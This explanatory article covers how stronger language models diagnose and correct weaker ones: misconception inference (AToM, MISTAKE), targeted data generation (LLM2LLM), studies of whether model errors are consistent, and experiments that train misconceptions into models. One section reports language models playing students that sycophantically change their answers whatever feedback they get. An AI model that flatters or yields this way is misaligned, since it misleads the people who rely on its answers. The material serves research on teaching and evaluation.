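# Teaching language models from their own mistakes: how stronger models diagnose and correct weaker ones

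## What it means to teach a model from its own mistakes

A large language model can teach a smaller one by tailoring its teaching to the smaller model's errors. Suppose a small model answers the problem 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5, where the right answer is 5/6. The larger model could write out the correct solution, as it would for any other student. Or it could work out that the small model added the numerators (1 + 1) and the denominators (2 + 3), and reply that 2/5 can't be the sum because it is smaller than 1/2, one of the numbers being added. *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), an analysis of a school programme on fractions, suggests this counter-example for pupils, who often make the same error. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) reproduces the error in a simulated student, a program or model that imitates a learner with a set misconception.

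The larger model in this exchange is the *teacher model*, which chooses or writes the explanations or training examples. The smaller one is the *student model*. The student can learn in two ways. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the effect lasts. In *in-context learning*, the student reads examples or explanations in its prompt and can use them only while they stay there, because its weights do not change.

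*Distillation*, the usual way to pass ability from a large model to a small one, trains the small model (the student) on the outputs or output probabilities of the large one (the teacher). Ordinarily, the teacher solves a set of problems once and every student trains on the same solutions, including students that can already solve some of those problems. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word), so the training is based on what that student wrote. *Error-aware teaching* is any teaching whose content depends on the individual student's errors.

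### Five levels of knowledge about an error

*Diagnosis* is the step in which the teacher works out what is wrong. It can range from marking a problem as failed to describing the student's faulty method.

| Level | What the teacher knows | In the case of 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Nothing about the error; the student simply learns to match the teacher | The student trains on a solution that ends in 5/6 |
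| Failed items | Which problems the student got wrong | 1/2 + 1/3 goes on a list of failures |
| Weak skill | What kind of problem the failures have in common | The student does badly at adding fractions with unlike denominators |
| Wrong step | Where in the solution the error enters | The line that turns 2 and 3 into a denominator of 5 |
| Wrong rule | A rule that produces the failures | The student adds numerators and denominators separately |

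On-policy distillation only partly fits this scheme. The teacher's scores can show where the student's text goes wrong, but the method doesn't require the teacher to diagnose the error.

A teacher that knows only that a student is weak at adding fractions can predict that it will get 3/4 + 1/2 wrong. If the teacher knows that the student adds the numerators and denominators separately, it can also predict the answer, 4/6, and that the student will multiply fractions correctly. Knowing the rule is much more useful to a teacher, but the rule is much harder to infer from a single reply, which may have been a guess. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) train models to infer the misconception behind a wrong answer, which is useful only if the student was following a rule.

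### Whether language models have misconceptions

A *misconception* is a wrong rule or belief that a learner applies consistently, so it predicts the learner's errors on new problems. A *slip* is an isolated error that does not come from such a rule or belief. This distinction comes from research on human learners and may not carry over to language models, whose answers vary from one sample to the next.

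That variation allows a simple first test. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) takes each question a model got wrong and samples fifteen more answers. If all fifteen mean the same as the original wrong answer, the error counts as self-consistent; otherwise, it is inconsistent. An inconsistent error looks like a slip, but a self-consistent one isn't necessarily a misconception, because a misconception has to show up on new problems. A model could repeat one wrong date fifteen times and get every other date right.

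When language models add, they write the sum from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models handle this by looking only one digit ahead. This is enough for 147 + 293, because the middle digits add up to 13 and must produce a carry. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the last column. A model that looks only one digit ahead has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

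Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and measured accuracies between 94.6% and 98% for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The match is looser than it looks because their calculation treats all nineteen possible digit sums as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, which would put the rule's accuracy at 95%. The distribution of errors is better evidence. On five sets of 100 problems, each with a different pattern of carries, both models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, and did well in the other three. These are small, older models, but one wrong rule predicts their failures on new sums.

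Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for the source of errors inside a model. They trained a small GPT-2-type model from scratch on synthetic school math problems, in which each quantity depends on others in a long chain, so they could tell exactly which step of a solution went wrong. They then froze the model and trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activity. One probe predicted whether a quantity was both needed for the answer and ready to compute. It was right about 98% of the time or better over all quantities, but only 40% to 61% of the time on the first wrong quantity in a failed solution. In about half of those cases, then, the model's internal state already marked the quantity as ready when it was not.

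Some faults were visible even earlier. On certain unfamiliar problems, the model reached the right answer but computed quantities that the question did not require. In 51% to 83% of these cases, depending on the test set, a probe of the model's internal state had classified the unneeded quantity as necessary before the model wrote its first step. Ye and colleagues concluded that many of the model's reasoning mistakes are systematic, meaning that they are already present in the internal state and do not arise from the random choice of words. But they did not trace the mistakes to a wrong rule that one could write down.

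Errors can also persist throughout training. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained OPT, a model design from Meta, on 100 million words. They tested copies saved during training on 67 classes of sentence pairs, each pair containing one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The model favoured the ungrammatical sentences early in training in 24 classes, and still did so at the end in all but one of them. It did not switch from an early correct preference to a wrong one in any class.

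Manna and colleagues propose that the model first learns which words tend to appear next to each other, and that in some classes this favors the wrong sentence. For example, "about" follows "is" some 649 times as often as "irritating" does, which favors the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to" over the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to". They judged 14 of the 24 classes suitable for testing this idea and found that 12 agreed with it, but they did this by inspection and had not yet built the word-pair model needed to test it properly. Of the other ten classes, five compare badly matched sentences and five show hardly any preference, so it is safer to count about a dozen stubborn errors than 24.

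More recent models also repeat their mistakes. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked questions in which an imaginary company gives a familiar word a special meaning, and withheld the definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those (41%) ten further samples all gave the same wrong answer. With the company's definition in the prompt, accuracy rose from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own explanation of the word, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanation repaired 86 errors and caused 79 new ones. Whether this is a misconception is debatable, since the ordinary meaning of a word is a sensible guess without the definition. But the error is stable and has an identifiable cause, and the model could not repair it from its own knowledge.

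A stronger teacher may also fail to catch the student's mistakes, because a teacher that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as right. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors on these questions, but DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, the overlap would have been 29%.

Other work finds that models' mistakes are often inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, which is wrong in the same way every time, and variance, which changes from sample to sample. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, the share due to variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, seems to report the opposite. Althoubi ran two Qwen3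 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51%.

The two results can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Althoubi compares some reasoning with none and counts only wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues compare longer with shorter reasoning, and harder questions tend to draw out longer reasoning. Even in Althoubi's data, two wrong answers to a problem from the AIME mathematics competition matched only 19% to 26% of the time with reasoning on. Models make both kinds of error, and on hard problems that call for long reasoning, a teacher should expect many errors that don't come from a wrong rule.

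### Training a misconception into a model

Researchers can also study misconceptions by deliberately training a model on them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on text in which every mathematical problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 44% and 49% at every size from 3.5 to 86 million parameters, so the models showed no preference for the truth. The models did prefer the correct method to one false rule that was constructed differently, so they don't always learn a consistent error as readily as the truth.

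In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with algebra errors that real pupils make. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters until each solved at least 90% of a range of linear equations. They then fine-tuned each model on worked solutions with a single misconception, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. The models learned the wrong rule, but they also became less accurate on equations to which the rule could not apply.

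Adding correct examples to the training mix fixed this. A ratio of 25%, or one correct example for every four with the error, was enough for a model to reproduce the misconception where it belonged and solve the other equations correctly. Training on ten misconceptions at once did less damage than training on one. With at least 100 examples of each, the models learned the misconceptions, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the contrast among many errors helps models distinguish the correct method, but they did not test this. Models that saw only wrong final answers, without the written steps, reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples.

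To diagnose an error, a teacher should ask the same question repeatedly before it looks for a wrong rule, because the error may be a slip with no rule behind it. It cannot rely on the student's hesitation to locate errors, since on the redefined words in Wu and Xiao's tests, disagreement among ten samples separated wrong answers from right ones barely better than chance. Once the teacher suspects a rule, it should try new problems on which the rule predicts a specific wrong answer, and read the student's working where there is any. It should probably also include problems that the student already solves, because the effects of training on a narrow set of examples can spread beyond their target. Liu and colleagues showed this for training in errors, and it is a reasonable guess that it also holds for training in corrections.

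### Why a gain needs an untargeted control

Suppose that the small model is trained on a hundred examples chosen to expose its wrong rule and then adds fractions correctly. The improvement may have come from the stronger model's worked solutions in those examples rather than from the diagnosis. Ordinary distillation would have supplied a hundred worked solutions without any diagnosis.

To test whether diagnosing a student's errors helps, it can be compared with an *untargeted control*, in which a second student gets the same amount of teaching from the same teacher, chosen without regard to its errors. Only an improvement over this control is evidence that the diagnosis helped. One such control gives the student examples that the teacher wrote for another student's mistakes. A related tool is the *ablation*, which removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributed.

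The choice of control also determines which kind of teacher knowledge the experiment shows to be useful. If the control student practises mathematics in general, the other student may do better just because it saw more fraction problems, which would show that it helps to know the weak skill. To show that it helps to know the wrong rule, researchers need to give the control student the same number of fraction problems, from a teacher that knows the student is weak at fractions but doesn't know which wrong rule it follows.

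Krestnikov's work shows how much a result can mislead without the right comparison. Krestnikov withdrew a claim in an early version that relied on how often a model preferred the correct solution to a sampled wrong one. That rate rose from 47% to 79% when the number of false rules in the training text went from one to two. But with two rules, the probability of error is split between two wrong answers, so each is easier to beat. Compared with all the wrong answers together, the correct solution held 47.9% of the probability with one rule and 47.8% with two.

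*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) was an early demonstration that one model's explanations can help another, and it included the right kind of comparisons. It compared letting the teacher choose which problems to explain with choosing them at random. It also compared explanations fitted to the student with explanations from a teacher that had seen only random human examples.

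## Choosing examples to correct an inferred misconception

In Saha and colleagues' experiments, the teacher wrote explanations, so a student could gain from their quality as well as from how well they fit its errors. The effect of fit is easier to isolate when the teacher can only choose examples. The teacher picks a problem, the student answers, and the teacher reveals the correct answer, which is the same for every student. One teacher can then do better than another only by picking more useful problems.

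In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Alexis Ross and Jacob Andreas of MIT built AdapT, a test bed in which each simulated student starts with a misconception the teacher has to work out. They also built AToM, a teacher that infers the misconception from the student's answers and picks the next example to correct it. Of the machine experiments, this one comes closest to what a classroom teacher does. But the students are probabilistic programs, not language models, and Ross and Andreas listed the possible misconceptions in advance.

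### The students in AdapT

A simulated student in AdapT consists of a set of possible rules and a probability for each. Its "belief" in a rule is just that probability. The student answers a problem by sampling from the answers that its rules predict. When the teacher reveals the correct answer, the student shifts probability towards the rules that predicted it, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. A teacher that knows the student's starting probabilities can therefore calculate exactly how any example will change them.

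AdapT covers three subjects. In fraction arithmetic, there are three possible rules for adding and three for multiplying, which makes nine combinations.

| | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Make common denominators, then add the numerators | Multiply the numerators and the denominators |
| Always wrong | Add the numerators and the denominators | Make common denominators, then multiply only the numerators |
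| Sometimes wrong | Add only the numerators if the denominators are equal; otherwise add both | Multiply only the numerators if the denominators are equal; otherwise multiply both |

One type of student adds correctly but uses parts of that procedure when multiplying. The other multiplies correctly and makes the opposite mistake when adding. Children often make both errors.

The second subject is the English past tense, with four classes of verb: "clasp" takes -ed, "smile" takes -d, "cry" changes its y to -ied, and "stop" doubles its last consonant. Each of the four types of student knows three classes and knows nothing about the other, which is a gap in knowledge more than a misconception.

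In the third subject, the student has to learn what a mystery machine called "wug" does to a number x. For some numbers wug is undefined, and for the rest it returns a·x + b. Suppose wug is undefined above 2 and otherwise returns x + 7. One type of student has the right value of b but believes wug is undefined above 4. The other knows when wug is undefined but believes b is 3.

The first of these students is wrong only about the numbers 3 and 4, so examples with other numbers don't correct its misconception. If the teacher picks whole numbers between -20 and 20 at random, it will choose 3 or 4 about once in twenty tries. A teacher that has worked out what the student believes can choose them right away.

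### How AToM infers a misconception and picks an example

AToM works in two steps. It first asks how probable the student's answers would be for each type of student, and keeps the type that explains them best:

α̂ = the type α that maximises Σᵢ log p(ŷᵢ | earlier examples, xᵢ, α)

Here xᵢ is the i-th problem and ŷᵢ is the student's answer to it. The formula includes the earlier examples because the student learns during the lesson, so early errors followed by correct answers may be the expected pattern for one type of student.

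AToM then looks through the available examples for the one that would leave a student of that type with the most probability on the correct rule, h*:

next example = the pair (x, y) that maximises p(h* | earlier examples, x, y, α̂)

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose that a teacher thinks it equally likely that a student multiplies wrongly (type A) or adds wrongly (type B). It asks for 1/5 × 2/5, and the student answers 2/5. A type A student would give this answer with probability 0.90. A type B student would give it only by a slip, with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule:

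P(A | answer) = (0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.450 / 0.475 ≈ 0.95

One answer has raised the teacher's confidence in type A from about 50% to about 95%. A second answer that was equally strong evidence for type A would raise it to 99.7%, while one that was equally strong evidence for type B would return it to 50%. Later answers can therefore outweigh a misleading one caused by a slip.

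To see which example should come next, suppose that a type A student is sure how to add but, for multiplication, gives 10% probability to the correct rule and 45% to each of the two wrong ones. A type B student is sure how to multiply and has the same split for addition. Each rule gives probability 0.90 to the answer it predicts and, if that answer is wrong, 0.05 to the correct one. The table shows how much probability the student would put on the correct rule for its weak operation after one more example, not counting what it learned when the teacher corrected its first answer.

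| Next example | Type A (multiplies wrongly) | Type B (adds wrongly) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/7 × 3/7 = 6/49 | 67% | 10% |
| 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 17% | 10% |
| 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | 10% | 67% |
| 2/7 + 3/7 = 5/7 | 10% | 17% |

For type A, the best example is a multiplication with equal denominators, because both wrong rules give the same incorrect answer, 6/7. With unequal denominators, the "sometimes wrong" rule gives the correct answer, 1/6, so the example contradicts only the other rule. Type B needs an addition with unequal denominators, where both wrong rules give 2/5.

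If the teacher didn't know the student's type and chose between the two best examples at random, the student would end up at 38% on average. The student would reach 64% with the 95% inference, and 67% if the teacher were certain of the type. In this made-up case, a single informative answer helps almost as much as being told the student's type.

AToM keeps the best-fitting student type and teaches as if that type were certain, ignoring the remaining 5% probability, though it can switch types after the next answer. It also doesn't ask questions solely to learn about the student. Ross and Andreas suggest accounting for the uncertainty and adding such questions. Leaving out the questions probably matters little for fractions, since a problem that exposes a wrong rule is usually also a good one for correcting it.

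A teacher can correctly identify the type of misconception without knowing the exact rule the student follows. For example, a student that answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 may always add the denominators, or may add them only when they differ. The problem 2/7 + 3/7 would distinguish these rules, because the first gives 5/14 and the second gives 5/7.

### Results with simulated students

Ross and Andreas compared AToM with a teacher that picks examples at random and with a *non-adaptive* teacher, which uses AToM's formula for choosing examples but never revises its initial guess about the student's type. AToM and the non-adaptive teacher differ only in whether they learn from the student's answers, so comparing them shows how much diagnosis helps. A third baseline, which was given the student's true type, showed how well a teacher would do with a perfect diagnosis.

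They also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Its prompt contained the correct rule, the possible rules, the types of student, and an instruction to work out which type it was teaching. GPT-4 chose the problems and a program supplied the correct answers, so GPT-4's calculation errors didn't reach the student.

Each lesson ran for 40 examples, or 50 for verbs. AToM did almost as well as the teacher that knew the student's type, and better than the non-adaptive teacher. So in this setting a teacher can infer the student's type from the answers, and using them speeds up learning. GPT-4 did better than random choice but worse than both AToM and the non-adaptive teacher.

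GPT-4 still fell short of the non-adaptive teacher when Ross and Andreas told it the student's type, so diagnosis was not its only problem. Knowing the type did lead it to give more examples aimed at the student's weakness, and in the function task it concentrated on numbers like 3 and 4 early in the lesson. It chose much the same mix of examples for both kinds of function student when it had to infer the type.

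At the end of each lesson, the researchers asked GPT-4 what type of student it had taught. It was always right for verbs, which had four student types, but was right only 66.67% of the time for fractions and 53.47% for functions, which each had two types, so a guess would be right half the time. For functions, its accuracy was 64.2% after ten examples and fell steadily from there. Ross and Andreas attribute this to recency bias, because GPT-4 relied too much on the latest answers, when the student was making fewer mistakes. AToM avoids this problem because its formula counts every answer from the start.

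AToM also had an advantage over any classroom teacher because its internal model of the student was the same kind of program as the student, with the same setting for how much the student trusts the answers it sees. The simulations show that diagnosis helps when the teacher's model of how students learn is correct, but not how much of the benefit would remain if that model were wrong, as it would be for a language model or a person.

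### Results with people

For the human experiment, Ross and Andreas recruited people with some programming experience through the online recruitment service Prolific. Each participant had ten minutes to work out a wug machine. To plant a misconception, the researchers gave them a note with two hints, one right and one wrong, from a "Dr. Smith" who was "pretty sure, but not totally confident" of them. The resulting beliefs were new and weakly held, unlike a rule for adding fractions that a child has used for months.

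Each teacher gave five lessons in each of 22 conditions, which paired eleven machines with two types of misconception. The researchers scored how much of the machine each participant had worked out at each point in the lesson. Random teaching scored 0.205, while AToM and GPT-4 both scored between 0.27 and 0.28, about a third more. Both differences were statistically significant.

The whole benefit came from people with the wrong idea of when wug is undefined. For those with the wrong value of b, neither teacher was significantly better than random examples. The simulations would not have predicted this pattern, because simulated students with the wrong idea of when wug is undefined learned quickly under every teacher, which left little room for a good teacher to help.

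Again choosing between two types of misconception, AToM identified the correct one 71.33% of the time and GPT-4 52.61%, which is barely better than chance. GPT-4 still taught people as well as AToM did, so its advantage over random teaching probably came from something other than accurate diagnosis.

Ross and Andreas point to the order of the examples. GPT-4 tended to start with numbers near zero and work outwards, whereas AToM started with ones far from zero, because these rule out more functions. In the machine that returns x + 7, wug(-10) = -3 fits only one pair of values for a and b within the permitted ranges, while wug(1) = 8 fits seven. The input -10 is therefore the most informative for a program that checks every pair at once, but a person would probably rather see wug(0) = 7, which gives b without any calculation.

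The researchers then combined the two teachers by giving GPT-4 AToM's running diagnosis during the lesson. The combination beat random teaching but did no better than either teacher alone.

The human experiment had no non-adaptive teacher for comparison, so it shows that well-chosen examples help people, but not that they help because they fit the person's misconception. AdapT's evidence that diagnosing the misconception helps comes from the simulated students.

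### Inferring misconceptions without a list

AToM can only find misconceptions that someone has already written down. Listing them is manageable for nine combinations of fraction rules but impractical for most subjects. The models that Ross and Andreas later trained for MISTAKE instead generate a description of the misconception.

The method starts from questions with known correct answers and needs no record of students' mistakes. For each question, a language model invents three wrong answers. A second model proposes a misconception that would explain each one, and a third works through the question as a student with that misconception would. If the third model reaches the same wrong answer, the proposed misconception gets more weight in the training data. The researchers fine-tune the second and third models on these data, use the fine-tuned models to generate better data, and repeat the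 cycle.

One of the questions asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and -10, which is 27. If the wrong answer is 17, the model might propose that the student thinks the range is the largest number. A simulated student with this belief also answers 17, so the explanation passes. If the wrong answer is 2, the explanation that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest will probably fail, because it is too vague to lead a simulated student to 2.

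This check covers only part of AToM's formula. It tests whether the misconception makes the answer likely, but not how common the misconception is among students, and several explanations can pass the check for the same answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) examines this ambiguity by generating different lines of reasoning that lead to the same wrong answer.

Ross and Andreas tested MISTAKE on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with school mathematics questions from the education company Eedi. Teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconceptions behind many of them. The results improved on every measure, but not by much:

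| Task | Before | After | GPT-4.1, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the wrong answer that a stated misconception leads to | 40.83% | 44.43% | 66.3% |
| Infer the misconception behind a wrong answer (maximum 1) | 0.178 | 0.204 | 0.271 |

For the second score, a program ranks all the misconceptions in the dataset, a list the training doesn't need, by their similarity to the model's proposal. The model earns 1 if the teachers' description ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, with zero for anything beyond 25th place. A score of 0.204 is about what a model would get if the right description ranked fifth every time.

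The check helped more with another task, writing wrong options for multiple-choice tests. When the researchers kept only the invented answers that passed, the share matching one of the teachers' own rose from 22.56% to 37.14%. For GPT-4.1, the share rose from 44.7% to 49.0%. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions, so it was far better at answering them correctly than at producing the wrong answer a given misconception would lead to. Ross and Andreas left the use of these models in actual tutoring to future work, so MISTAKE improves diagnosis but has not been shown to help students learn more.

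A conversation gives the teacher more evidence than a single answer. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses 922 real tutoring conversations in which human tutors had judged it at least 75% likely that the student had a particular misconception. The conversations cover 546 different misconceptions, most of which occur only once. No misconception in the test set appears in the training data, so a model can't do well by memorising them.

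The system first writes its own hypothesis about the misconception, then finds the most similar descriptions on the tutors' list and has a language model rank them. The final diagnosis must come from that list. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversation and all 546 descriptions at once, it scored poorly, and simple keyword matching ranked the right description first more often. The best version of the three-stage system used a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with only 7 billion parameters. Writing a hypothesis helped this model, but the benefit was small or mixed for some other models.

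### Language models as simulated students

A language model playing a student could read explanations and ask questions, which AdapT's students can't do, but it may be too easy to teach. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) prompted language models to play students who had given a wrong answer because of a misconception. The models then received feedback aimed at that misconception, received feedback aimed at a different one, or were told only that the answer was wrong. They changed their answers at high and nearly equal rates in all three cases.

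A student that improves as much after a wrong diagnosis as after a right one is useless for testing diagnoses. In AdapT, by contrast, a student that is weak at multiplication gains nothing from an addition problem.

One way round this is to keep the misconception outside the model. *AdaTutor* (2026) maintains a separate record that marks each of the student's skills as mastered, unmastered or affected by a misconception. For a misconception, the record can include the wrong method, when it applies and an example. The system updates the record during the conversation and instructs the model to answer from it. The simulated student can hold a conversation, but its misconceptions still come from a prepared list. Fine-tuning a misconception into the model, as Liu and colleagues did, might make the student less likely to abandon its error in response to irrelevant feedback.

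### Whether newer models reason about the learner

GPT-4's weak results in AdapT date from 2023. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task that people had already done. To "mentalize" is to reason about what someone else knows or believes.

The task uses a map of points joined by one-way links, with a reward at each point. A learner travels from top to bottom and collects rewards, but it knows only some of the links. The teacher sees the whole map and the learner's route, and may reveal one link. In one example from the instructions, the learner collects rewards of 2, 1 and 1. The second point on its route also has a link to a reward of 3. The learner can't have known about this link, or it would have taken it, so revealing it raises the total from 4 to 6.

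An optimal teacher considers every set of links T that the learner might know and chooses the link x with the highest expected benefit:

U(x) = Σ P(T | route) × [V(T with x added) − V(T)]

V is the largest total reward the learner can collect with the links it knows. As in AToM, the teacher infers what the learner knows from its behaviour and then picks the most useful thing to reveal. A simpler teacher could reveal the link between the two largest rewards, but the learner may already know that link.

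Each model did the task about 30 to 40 times, with 40 maps each time and no feedback. Most models scored close to the optimal teacher, and the optimal teacher's formula predicted their choices better than rules of thumb did. People were more sharply divided than the models between those who reasoned about the learner and those who used a shortcut. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also showed a mixture of strategies.

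Harootonian and colleagues then asked some of the models to name three links that the learner probably didn't know before choosing one to reveal. The models gave sensible answers, but on later maps without this step they taught no better overall, and some taught worse. The same exercise helped people in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, the study that supplied the task, by leading more of them to reason about the learner. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that people avoid such reasoning because it takes effort, which may not be true of language models. Many of the models also scored near the top of the scale already, so they had little room to improve.

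Similarly, GPT-4 didn't teach better when given AToM's diagnosis. In both cases the prompt included a plausible account of the learner and the teaching didn't improve, so a system that writes a diagnosis before its lesson may not be using it.

The graph task is easier than AdapT's in several ways, so it is hard to tell how far the models have advanced since then. The instructions state that the learner takes the best route it knows, and they include worked examples of good advice. The teacher makes only one choice per learner, so it doesn't have to keep track of a long lesson. The learner is missing some links but never believes in one that doesn't exist, so the teacher only has to fill a gap in its knowledge, not correct a wrong rule.

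The close match with the optimal teacher doesn't show how the models choose. Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned to produce good advice directly from maps and paths, without representing what the learner knows. They propose using maps on which that method would fail, and learners that don't always take the best route they know.

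## Writing new practice problems from a student's wrong answers

AToM picks from a supply of ready-made examples, and its students are small programs. Someone fine-tuning a real language model may have only a hundred examples of the task. A stronger model can write more. In *LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024), it bases new examples only on the ones the student got wrong.

### How LLM2LLM works

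The method starts from a *seed set*, a small collection of questions with correct answers. In the main experiments the student was Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and the teacher was GPT-3.5. Each round has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the student on the seed set and on everything the teacher has written so far.
2. Test the student on the seed questions, which it has just trained on.
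3. For each seed question it still gets wrong, ask the teacher for one similar question with a worked answer.
4. Discard new questions that have the wrong format or nearly copy an existing one.
5. Add the rest to the training set and start again with a fresh copy of the original student.

Lee and colleagues ran ten rounds and reported results for the student from the best round. The teacher's part cost only 35 cents with a seed set of 74 mathematics questions.

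For mathematics, the teacher's prompt contains the failed question, the answer key, and an instruction to replace names and numbers where possible, so that the student can't succeed by memorising. In the example given to the teacher, the original question is about Betty, who is saving for a $100 wallet, already has half the money, and gets $15 from her parents and twice as much from her grandparents. The new question is about a $150 wallet, with different savings and gifts.

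The prompt contains the question the student failed but not the student's wrong answer, so two students that fail the same question for different reasons get the same kind of practice. That practice may not address the student's mistake. Suppose a student multiplies fractions correctly unless the denominators are equal, in which case it multiplies only the numerators. It gets 2/7 × 3/7 wrong, answering 6/7. A teacher given only this problem and its correct answer, 6/49, might change the numbers and write 2/5 × 3/4, which the student can already solve.

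LLM2LLM mainly gives the student extra practice rather than correction, because the teacher never diagnoses the student's errors. In other methods, the teacher rewrites the student's own attempt.

### Why new questions come only from seed questions

The teacher writes new questions only from seed questions the student got wrong, never from questions it wrote in an earlier round. One reason is that some of the teacher's questions contained logical errors, and a new question modelled on a faulty one may repeat the error.

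The other reason is the size of the training set. Suppose that there are n seed questions and that the student fails a share pᵢ of the available questions in round i. The two policies then give these totals after j rounds:

seed questions only: n × (1 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pⱼ)

all questions: n × (1 + p₁) × (1 + p₂) × … × (1 + pⱼ)

The first total grows by at most n per round, while the second grows like compound interest. Lee and colleagues tried both policies with 100 seed questions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. After ten rounds, the teacher had written 471 questions under the first policy and 4,302 under the second. These totals are roughly what would result if the student failed about 46% of the available questions every round.

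The student trained on the larger set also did worse, answering 18.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for the student trained on the smaller set. On CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about American case law, the difference was small (63.8% against 64.5%).

### Gains at different seed sizes

Lee and colleagues varied the size of the seed set. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the student answered correctly.

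| Dataset | Seed questions | Questions the teacher added | Seed set only | LLM2LLM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74 | 391 | 1.0 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| GSM8K | 149 | 802 | 1.5 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| GSM8K | 747 | 2,573 | 21.3 | 30.9 | 9.7 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 14,925 | 36.0 | 41.2 | 5.2 |
| CaseHOLD | 225 | 490 | 33.9 | 66.5 | 32.6 |
| CaseHOLD | 4,500 | 505 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 1.2 |
| CaseHOLD | 45,000 | 5,805 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 0.2 |

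These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the same year, *LLMs-as-Instructors* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama 3 8B, Meta's next small model, scored 79.2% on GSM8K before any extra training.

The largest gains are also measured from a very low starting point. The researchers trained in batches of 128 examples and went through the data three times. The 74 seed questions fit in one batch, so the student's weights changed only about three times. Adding 391 questions raises that to about twelve updates, so some of the gain at this size may have come simply from more training.

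### Comparison with untargeted questions

Lee and colleagues also ran something close to an untargeted control. They called it AugGPT, after an earlier method in which ChatGPT rephrases training examples. In their version, the same teacher uses the same prompts to write new questions from the whole seed set, including the examples the student got right. The table shows the results, with the number of added questions in brackets. In SNIPS, the student has to identify what the user of a voice assistant wants; in TREC, what type of answer a question calls for; and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

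| Dataset | Seed questions | Seed set only | Untargeted questions | LLM2LLM | Advantage of LLM2LLM over untargeted, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 1.6 | 18.1 (500) | 23.7 (471) | 5.6 |
| CaseHOLD | 100 | 28.8 | 63.4 (200) | 64.5 (198) | 1.1 |
| SNIPS | 70 | 60.1 | 89.9 (70) | 92.1 (38) | 2.3 |
| TREC | 60 | 26.2 | 32.8 (120) | 78.8 (135) | 46.0 |
| SST-2 | 20 | 52.9 | 88.1 (40) | 92.7 (44) | 4.6 |

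LLM2LLM scored highest in every comparison, but untargeted questions usually provided most of the improvement. They accounted for 16.5 of the 22.1 points gained on GSM8K and 34.6 of the 35.7 on CaseHOLD.

TREC is the exception, but probably not a reliable one. A much cruder method, which randomly swaps, inserts and deletes words and replaces some with synonyms, reached 72.4% there. Accuracy on TREC also jumped from 26.2% to 80.8% when the seed set grew from 60 real questions to 90. With so little data, the untargeted student's low score may be due to chance.

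An ablation raises doubts about the advantage on GSM8K too. Lee and colleagues tried a version in which the teacher wrote five questions for each failure in a single round. This produced 490 questions, so the student must have failed about 98 of the 100 seed questions. Selecting the failures therefore excluded almost nothing, which made this version nearly the same as the untargeted control. It scored 16.3% and the control scored 18.1%, and this 1.8-point gap gives some idea of how much the scores vary by chance.

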